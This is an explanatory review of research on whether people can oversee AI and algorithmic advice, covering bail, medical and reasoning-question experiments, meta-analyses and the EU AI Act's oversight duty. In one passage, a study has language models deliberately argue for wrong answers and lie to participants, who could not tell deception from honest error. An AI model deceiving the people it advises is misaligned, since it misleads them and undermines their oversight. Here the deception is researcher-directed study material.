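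The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's in these two experiments and the used-car experiment.

| Experiment | What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| | Separate verdicts and explanations added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |
| Obscure facts (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
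| | Explanation added | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources added | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| | Both added | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Answer and links | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | Uncertainty of whole answer added | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| | Uncertainty of each step added | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Uncertainty of each word added | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

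The negative gaps for obscure facts come from the choice of questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People rated the explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7.

Sources worked better, since adding them to a bare answer raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of this gap may reflect other differences between people who check sources and people who don't. Having sources on the screen also made people more confident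 in their answers, even when Theta was wrong.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). For example, one of Theta's explanations said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 430 million and 213 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

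In the medical experiment, people who saw no uncertainty display were right about 66% of the time with an AI that was right half the time, so they caught many of its errors. Adding uncertainty displays did not improve their accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall, and showing the uncertainty of each step led them to click fewer links and do fewer searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to feel able to judge reliability without checking elsewhere.

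An uncertainty display can only help if the AI is more uncertain when it is wrong, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedging. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right.

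These results suggest that people catch more errors when they have a practical way to check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), similarly finds that sources and visible contradictions tend to reduce reliance on false answers, while general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Telling people which kinds of case an AI tends to get wrong looks more promising, although few studies have tried it. More broadly, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which attempts to improve reliance helped, five in which they did harm and six in which they had no clear effect.

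### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

An AI can improve people's decisions even when the AI alone would do better still. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) examines these two comparisons separately in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

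The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, it would have been better to give the whole task to whichever did it better alone.

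People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from the same research team. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who knew about birds could tell when to ignore it. The hypothesis fits the arithmetic of overrides, because most overrides by a person who knows less than the AI will do harm unless that person is unusually good at choosing when to disagree.

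The type of task also mattered. Decisions between fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while writing and other creative tasks showed a small gain that could have been due to chance (g = 0.19). Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Most of the experiments in that analysis predate modern chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Using 420 papers available by 26 October 2026, they again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong.

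In the new analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but such a gain can come simply from accepting more advice from a stronger AI. The case for explanations may be better when people also get feedback on outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the earlier data and found this combination promising.

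An agency may also not know in advance whether its staff or its algorithm is better, or the law may require it to keep a human in charge. In either case, it would want to know whether the algorithm improves on current decisions, and the average result on that question is encouraging.

### Showing advice only where it may help

If people struggle to decide when to follow an algorithm, software could make part of that choice for them. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried this with the bail task and algorithm from the 2019 experiment by Green and Chen (the same Chen). They started from the 2019 data, where participants' first answers in the Update condition were closer to the outcome than the algorithm's estimate in 36% of predictions. In 32% of those cases, participants made their answer worse after seeing the estimate.

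The new system waited for a person's own prediction, then showed the algorithm's estimate only if that estimate seemed likely to be closer to the outcome. It learned when to show the estimate from 6,250 predictions that people had made without help, along with the true outcomes. Then 1,096 people each predicted the risk for 50 defendants. The scores below use Green and Chen's rule, in which 1 is a perfect prediction.

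| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| In every case, after a first answer | 0.770 |
| Where the system expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Where it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 |

Selective advice worked better than constant advice, even though people saw it in only 37% of cases. They accepted 73.5% of the estimates they saw, compared with 30.5% when they saw one in every case. Most of that difference seems to come from seeing advice less often, since people also accepted 68.3% of estimates shown in randomly chosen cases. The improvement in the score, though, appears to come from the choice of cases. The 0.825 is an upper limit, because choosing the cases perfectly requires knowing what each defendant will do.

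People with selective advice still scored below the algorithm alone. They beat it on a simpler measure that subtracts the error without squaring it, but overconfident answers can score higher on that measure than accurate ones. For a defendant whose risk is 30%, answering 0% would score 0.70 on average, while answering 30% would score only 0.58.

Selective advice lowered the false positive rate to 22.9%, from 38.0% with constant advice, but raised the false negative rate to 51.4%, from 41.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

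*Beyond AI advice* proposes instead that the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person settling any disagreement, so nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, this arrangement is right about 80.5% of the time. In practice, some cases are hard for everyone, so the gain would usually be smaller, and a second reviewer costs money.

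### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, as the Act classes them, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions or performs unexpectedly, and disregard or reverse its outputs. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

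Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can use the human overseer to justify adopting a faulty system and then blame that person when it fails. Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the proposal to public review.

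The best reply to Green is that Article 14 puts duties on the people who design the system, and the Act separately requires organisations that use it to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is different from relying on an untrained person to find errors by intuition. Most of the experiments tested much weaker oversight than the Act requires. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. When laypeople could search the web, they rejected about half of the AI's wrong medical answers and fewer than a fifth of its right ones. People who were better than the AI at a task also tended to improve on its results. An overseer who doesn't judge individual cases well can still be useful, for example by shutting down a system that has plainly broken.

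This reply shows that effective oversight is possible, but not that a particular agency has achieved it. A trained official who sees only the same file as the algorithm may have no way to check its output, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Green's demand for evidence in advance therefore still applies. The agency could gather that evidence by testing its own staff on past cases with known outcomes and comparing how often they follow right and wrong outputs.

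The duty does not apply yet. The EU has postponed it from the original date of 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and some uses in courts. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

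## Does feedback help people judge?

People may struggle to judge an algorithm because nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Outcome feedback* means telling someone, after a decision, what the right answer was or what happened. It made predictions worse in Green and Chen's bail and loan tasks, but feedback is hard to learn from in those tasks because a single rearrest or default is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was good. Feedback should help more when every question has a definite answer.

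### An assistant that is always wrong

If a person in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water, the pool's water level goes down. While the rock is in the floating canoe, it pushes aside its own weight in water, but once it sinks, it pushes aside only its own volume. In a pilot test, just 19% of students correctly answered whether the level would go up or down.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 two-choice questions of this kind about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In four preregistered experiments, people answered all the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers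 instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie.

In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. If participants had learned how reliable the model was, those whose model had always been right should have given in more often than those whose model had always been wrong.

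The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 American students, ended with a question the participant was unsure about. The third, with 420 students, ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model's advice on it was always wrong. The fourth had 386 adults, of whom 263 made the decisions and the rest acted as advisers. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation.

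| Experiment and adviser | Outcome feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
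| 4: Human, participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed a model with a perfect record far more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two experiments ran at different times. The table's figures for the third experiment come from the 203 students who had conversations.

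The other 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer, which is closer to a risk score. They followed it much less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the message when its source had always been right, and 6% did when its source had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The 67% of students who gave up their answer after feedback had been right, and on average they had been 95% sure. Without feedback, only 38% gave up their answer to the same model. Trusting a model that had been right four times running was sensible. Feedback had taught the students how accurate the model generally was, but it had also made them less likely to keep their own answer when the model was wrong. An official who learns from experience that a system is nearly always right could likewise defer to it when it makes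 a rare mistake.

### Noticing errors without acting on them

Students caught some of the model's errors without feedback. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model's answer differed from theirs, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But although they had rejected several of the always-wrong model's answers, they did not conclude that its advice was bad, and by the fifth question they followed it about as often as they followed the always-right model.

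Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to blame the adviser. That would be reasonable caution, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants also caught fewer errors when they were less confident. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% confident, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. The difference was only about one point when participants were 50% confident, and people usually ask for advice when they are unsure.

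Students sometimes rated a model as less reliable but followed its answers anyway. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated how often each model had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right model 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each, but followed all three about equally. In the first experiment, which did give feedback, students rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure of their own answers, but Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at only about 40%.

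Without feedback, students' ratings in the second experiment did not distinguish a model that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong, and in the third experiment their estimates of how often the model was wrong did not track its actual error rate. Even with feedback, students could not tell why the model was wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

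These results complicate Green and Chen's finding that ratings of an algorithm were unrelated to its performance. Ratings can reflect large differences in accuracy, but an agency still won't learn how its staff use a system by asking whether they trust it.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who had answered the same questions and then had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. All the decision-makers had feedback. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. They already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before they had seen a track record. They mostly started with high trust in the AI and lost some when they saw mistakes.

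A perfect record helped the AI a great deal (90% against 55% for an AI that had been right half the time) but made no reliable difference for humans (51% against 45%). One explanation is that the human advisers argued badly even when defending the right answer. They made false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment doesn't show that people hold humans and machines to different standards, because participants weren't told whether their adviser was human or AI. Nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly, but those with a human were about evenly split.

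People can also learn how good an adviser is without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned to discount poor human advisers without seeing the correct answers. Anyone with a rough idea of the period would doubt an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450. A yes-or-no answer offers no such clue, and a fluent argument can make a bad answer sound plausible.

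It also matters that this model's messages were meant to persuade people, while most risk scores are just numbers. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and had only five short conversations. The experiments support the claim that feedback can teach people to tell a very good adviser from a very bad one, but they leave open whether it works for smaller differences.

### When feedback turns people away

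People can see an algorithm's mistakes and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people whether they wanted their pay to depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, although the human was the worse forecaster. Even those who had watched the algorithm outperform the human were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues think this happens because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

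The people who had watched both forecasters had the information they needed, so a lack of feedback can't explain their choice. A forecaster's mistakes are a reason to avoid it only if the alternative makes fewer. Mok and colleagues found the same faster loss of confidence in their loan experiment.

The experiments on conversations seem to show the opposite, since people followed the AI more than they followed humans. But a mixed record also reduced the AI's influence more than it reduced the humans'. Both sets of results fit a pattern in which people expect a lot from a machine at first and think much less of it when it fails. Whether they end up trusting it too much or too little depends on how good it is and which mistakes they happen to see.

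*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested feedback on a task much closer to a court's. Homophily is the tendency to trust those who resemble us. The researchers wanted to know whether people rely more on an algorithm that tends to agree with them. They recruited 862 people online and kept the 493 who passed demanding attention checks. Participants predicted whether defendants in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their answer.

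The researchers used two models that were each 66% accurate overall but disagreed about some defendants. In ten of the first 15 cases, they switched between the models so that the algorithm agreed with the participant nine times, five times or once, depending on the participant. Half of the participants also learned after each case whether the police had rearrested the defendant. Everyone then judged 15 more cases without feedback.

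How often the algorithm had agreed with people had little effect on how much they relied on it, but feedback reduced their reliance. In the group whose algorithm had rarely agreed with them, people who had received feedback matched its later predictions 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people who hadn't. Among people who received no feedback, those whose algorithm had agreed with them more often were more confident in their own predictions, an effect that was undetectable among people who did receive it. Agreement is poor evidence of being right, so feedback seems to have removed a source of false confidence here.

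It is harder to say whether people were right to rely on the algorithm less. In the ten cases where the researchers controlled agreement, the two models made opposite predictions, so in each case one was wrong. Whichever model they saw, participants with feedback probably learned that it was wrong in about half of those cases, which made it look less accurate than it was overall. They may have responded sensibly to an unrepresentative sample. Officials could face the same problem if they learn how an algorithm performed mainly in difficult or disputed cases.

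Fogliato and colleagues also paid some participants twice as much for correctly predicting a rearrest as for correctly predicting none, and did the reverse for others. Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, every group predicted rearrest in 57% to 59% of cases. The rewards were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will adjust their predictions once they are told how serious different errors are.

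### Reading a run of successes

Feedback can also mislead because people blame the wrong thing for a bad result. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, a Helsinki working paper, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed people 24 histories, each a sequence of eight successes and failures. Everyone saw the same histories, but some participants were told they came from an AI predicting share prices, some from a human doing so, and others from rolls of a die. For each history, participants decided whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. The analysis covers 810 of the 900 participants.

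People were more willing to count on success after a mostly successful history than after a mostly unsuccessful one, by 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the die. The gap between the human and the AI was statistically significant in the researchers' regression but not in their simpler test.

People seem to have underused past results for die rolls, the one case where those results were clearly informative. Each history of rolls had its own fixed threshold that a roll had to beat to succeed, and participants didn't know what it was. If the six thresholds are equally likely, a history with six successes in eight rolls implies about a 70% chance of success on the next roll, and one with two successes implies about 30%. A run of correct one-day share price predictions is weaker evidence of future success, because such predictions can easily be right by luck.

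After the 24 histories, participants learned how many ninth outcomes they had guessed correctly. The researchers had collected many of the histories more than once, with different ninth outcomes. This let them vary the scores by randomly giving some participants outcomes that made the most common answers right and others outcomes that made them wrong. In the AI group, participants averaged about 16 out of 24 with the favourable outcomes and 8 with the unfavourable ones.

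Participants then chose an AI or a human forecaster for a final round. Among those who had started with the AI, 65% chose it again after favourable outcomes and 47% after unfavourable ones. Among those who had started with the human, the corresponding figures were 25% and 12%. The effect of feedback did not differ significantly between the AI and the human. The outcomes were scores for the participants' own guesses and depended largely on chance, so they did not show which forecaster was better. A doctor or caseworker could likewise abandon a good tool after a bad month.

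### Knowing the error rate in advance

People use an algorithm more sensibly if they know how often it is wrong and how often they are. In one experiment, 162 psychology students in Sydney judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right. They were right about 94% of the time when the movement was clear, but those who practised on very faint movement were right only 53% of the time. They could press a key and wait a second to see the answer of an algorithm that was right 70% of the time at both levels of difficulty. The instructions stated the algorithm's accuracy. The best strategy was to ignore it in easy cases and follow it in hard ones.

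The students partly did this. They asked for the algorithm's answer in about 8% of easy cases and 30% to 40% of hard ones. When they asked in a hard case, they usually accepted the answer, and in easy cases they often spotted the algorithm's mistakes. They were right in 61% of hard cases, but would have been right in 70% if they had always followed the algorithm.

All the students had practised with feedback on each answer and then seen a total score. During the main task, half also saw a summary of their scores after every 80 cases, but this made no overall difference to how often they asked for help. So the summaries alone can't explain why students used the algorithm selectively. Knowing the algorithm's accuracy and having some sense of their own accuracy seems to have been enough. Judging their own accuracy was easy here because anyone can tell faint movement from clear movement.

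In a follow-up, 65 students saw the algorithm's score next to their own. They asked for its answer in about half of the hard cases. Telling some of them outright that it was best to use the algorithm selectively for hard cases did not detectably increase that share. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted to improve.

Among the students who consulted the algorithm about easy cases near the start, those who saw it fail more often did not go on to avoid it, either. This differs from what Dietvorst and colleagues found, perhaps because the instructions had told the students to expect a mistake in three cases out of ten, which made the errors less alarming.

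People can sometimes learn how an algorithm behaves without any feedback on whether it is right. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, without being given a description of it.

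The researchers theorize that people can do this only if an algorithm meets three conditions. It must follow an idea that comes readily to mind, the idea must form a single coherent concept, and the algorithm must apply it much as the person would. People predicted best when an algorithm met all three conditions, and did little better than guessing when it failed any of them. Some algorithms built on large language models were predictable, while some that only counted words were not.

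Popowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict what an algorithm would do, not whether they could tell if it was right. Being able to predict an algorithm's behaviour could still help an overseer notice a malfunction, since a surprising output would stand out. Many risk scores would probably fail the second condition, because they combine a person's age, record and circumstances in a way that matches no everyday concept.

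### How many cases does it take?

The table compares the kinds of feedback in these experiments.

| Experiment | What people learned | Could one result show that the adviser was wrong? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions (Jones and colleagues) | The right answer to each question | Yes | People told very good advisers from very bad ones |
| Forecasting (Dietvorst and colleagues) | How well an algorithm had performed, in some groups alongside a human | Only that a forecast had missed | People avoided the better forecaster |
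| Rearrest (Fogliato and colleagues) | What each defendant did | Only for a yes-or-no prediction | People relied on the algorithm less |
| Successes and failures (Herold and colleagues) | Their own total score | No | Fewer people stayed with a source after a bad score |
| Moving dots | The algorithm's accuracy, and their own score in practice | Yes, in easy cases | People used the algorithm mainly in hard cases |

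Feedback worked best where each question had a definite answer and the advisers differed greatly. An assistant's answer about the canoe can be judged right or wrong on its own, but a risk estimate can be checked only against a group of similar cases.

Even for yes-or-no predictions, individual experience is a poor way to detect modest differences in accuracy. Suppose a judge's predictions are right 62% of the time and an algorithm's are right 68% of the time. If each makes predictions about n separate defendants, the measured gap between them will vary by chance, typically by about one standard error:

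standard error = √((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.68 × 0.32) / n) = √(0.4532 / n)

A common rule is to treat a gap as real if it is at least two standard errors wide. For a gap of 0.06, the standard error must be 0.03, so n = 0.4532 / 0.03², or about 504 cases each for the judge and the algorithm. Even then, the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching the threshold, they would need nearly 1,000 cases each.

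This assumes that the two sets of cases are independent. Comparing the judge and the algorithm on the same defendants takes fewer cases, because only the cases where they disagree matter. If only the algorithm is right in 13% of cases and only the judge is right in 7%, about 218 cases are enough to meet the same rule. That is still far more than the 15 to 40 cases people saw in the bail and rearrest experiments. If each decided ten separate cases, the judge would appear more accurate than the algorithm about 30% of the time.

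Large differences in accuracy show up after far fewer cases. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time and the judge 60%, roughly ten cases each would be enough to detect the difference. This is one reason students could learn something from four conversations with a model that was always right or always wrong, while people who saw dozens of bail cases learned so little about the algorithm.

A summary can solve the counting problem, as it did in the dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, where a screen showed people the model's score. But the summary has to report the right information. A person's own score can't show whether the algorithm would have done better, and a single accuracy figure can hide the kinds of cases in which the algorithm does badly.

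None of these experiments made people wait long for feedback, so they show little about the effect of delay. If an official decides ten cases a week and outcomes take a year, she will have made about 500 more decisions before she learns how the first one turned out. By then, she may not remember why she followed or overrode the algorithm.

### What hospitals, courts and benefit offices find out

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in everyday life is often late, hard to interpret or missing. Diagnosis, bail and welfare decisions have these problems to different degrees, and in each, some errors are easier to see than others.

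Diagnosis comes closest to the questions with definite answers. If a mammogram looks suspicious, a biopsy can often show fairly soon whether the woman has cancer, so a radiologist can learn about false positives. False negatives can take years to emerge, and by then another doctor may be treating the patient. A radiologist who sees only the early results would learn of most of an AI system's false positives but few of the cancers it missed, and could wrongly conclude that it was too cautious.

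The outcome of a bail decision can take months or longer to arrive, and the judge never learns which people she detained unnecessarily, because only released defendants have a chance to reoffend or miss court (the "selective labels" problem). Fogliato and colleagues also warn that rearrest is an imperfect measure of whether someone committed a crime.

Feedback in welfare work depends heavily on who complains and whom the agency investigates. An honest claimant who loses her benefits knows at once that the decision is wrong, but the caseworker may find out only if she appeals, and perhaps not even then if another office handles it. If she gives up, her file can look just like a fraudulent claimant's. A fraudulent claim that the system misses also looks honest until somebody checks it.

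A single caseworker is therefore unlikely to see hundreds of cases with reliable answers, however long she works with the system. Her agency could collect such cases by investigating a random sample of claims, including ones the algorithm did not flag. It could then show staff how often they and the algorithm had wrongly flagged claims and how often they had wrongly cleared them.

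## Do doctors and patients know when to trust an AI diagnosis?

A radiologist may read thousands of scans alongside an AI system and learn the correct diagnosis for few of them, even though medicine should be one of the easier fields in which to learn when an algorithm is wrong. A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, and a patient whose doctor missed a blood clot may come back sicker. But doctors rarely order a biopsy after a scan that looks healthy, so diagnosis has its own version of the selective labels problem. Many conditions also have no decisive test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an enlarged heart, which only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish.

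### Chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality. The main analysis covers two broad types, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the tissue around it.

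Every radiologist worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the probabilities and the history. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

The researchers marked the answers against the judgment of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, who examined all 324 patients. An abnormality counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The specialists could be wrong, and if the AI correctly disagreed with them about a patient, its answer was marked wrong. The results held up when the researchers kept only the cases where the specialists' verdict was clear.

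Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, the AI gave the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. That made it better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's would have raised the AI's 85% to 88%.

The radiologists did not get that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4.0%.

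Carelessness and ignorance of the tool don't easily explain this. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. All participants had read about the AI's past performance and seen its output for 50 example patients before they started, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate.

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped when radiologists were unsure, and did harm when they had been confident that nothing was there. A radiologist who knew how much to rely on the AI's estimate in each case could not do worse by seeing it, because she could always keep her own answer.

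### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The version that fitted best was

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI evidence

An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists came close to that for their own reading but gave the AI a weight of about a quarter. This mistake alone would only have made the AI less useful, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still better than not adjusting at all.

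Radiologists also misjudged how much new evidence the AI gave them. The AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so the radiologist has already taken much of that information into account. The model of radiologists' decisions fits best when it assumes they ignore this overlap and treat the prediction as independent evidence.

Suppose that 10% of patients have some abnormality, that a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50% after reading the X-ray, and that the AI puts it at 30%. Three times the usual rate sounds like more bad news. But if the AI normally gives about 50% to X-rays that look this suspicious, then 30% is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should go below 50%. If she compares the AI's figure with the usual 10% instead, she goes up, to about 59% at the weights above. (The AI evidence is then the log-odds of 30% minus the log-odds of 10%, which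 is 1.35.)

In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, ignoring the overlap would have pushed their estimates the wrong way like this, and the AI did make those estimates worse. In another 25.1%, ignoring it would have moved the estimates in the right direction without going too far, and the AI improved them substantially. In the remaining 52.4%, the estimates could overshoot, and they became slightly worse. Averaged across all assessments, the AI's effect was close to zero.

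The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and other models of the same behaviour may be possible. But the finding that uncertain AI predictions did harm doesn't depend on the model.

They propose letting the AI decide alone where it is confident and a radiologist decide alone where it isn't, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The best division depends on the cost of errors. The radiologists' choices implied that a false positive was about half as bad as a false negative. On that basis, the AI should decide nearly all cases involving cloudy areas in the lungs if a missed case costs less than $100. If a missed case is costly enough, radiologists should decide about half.

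Noti and Chen's selective advice for bail was similar, but a person still decided every case. Letting a machine clear patients alone raises legal problems that the calculation doesn't account for. The dividing line was also calculated for a 2019 model, and a better model would do more of the work. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists could be trained to combine the evidence properly, which would make joint decisions worthwhile again.

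### Flawed advice from a chatbot

Doctors in a 2024 trial gained little from using a language model that outperformed them, even though language models give reasons for a diagnosis, which ought to make it easier to evaluate than a bare probability. The trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gave fifty doctors up to six written cases. Some doctors used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the others used only their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

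Doctors can also follow a chatbot when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

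Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors had no effect on the three cases where the advice was sound, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the others. But some of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on helpful advice. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so we can't tell from it whether doctors with an unreliable adviser do worse than doctors with none.

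A later trial with a similar method tested a way to help doctors notice the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a percentage and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

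This worked better than the uncertainty displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, perhaps because the ratings came from three other language models rather than from the adviser itself. The trial may overstate the method's benefit because researchers planted the errors. Other models can easily flag a planted mistake, but they learn from similar material to the adviser and may share the mistakes it makes naturally. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

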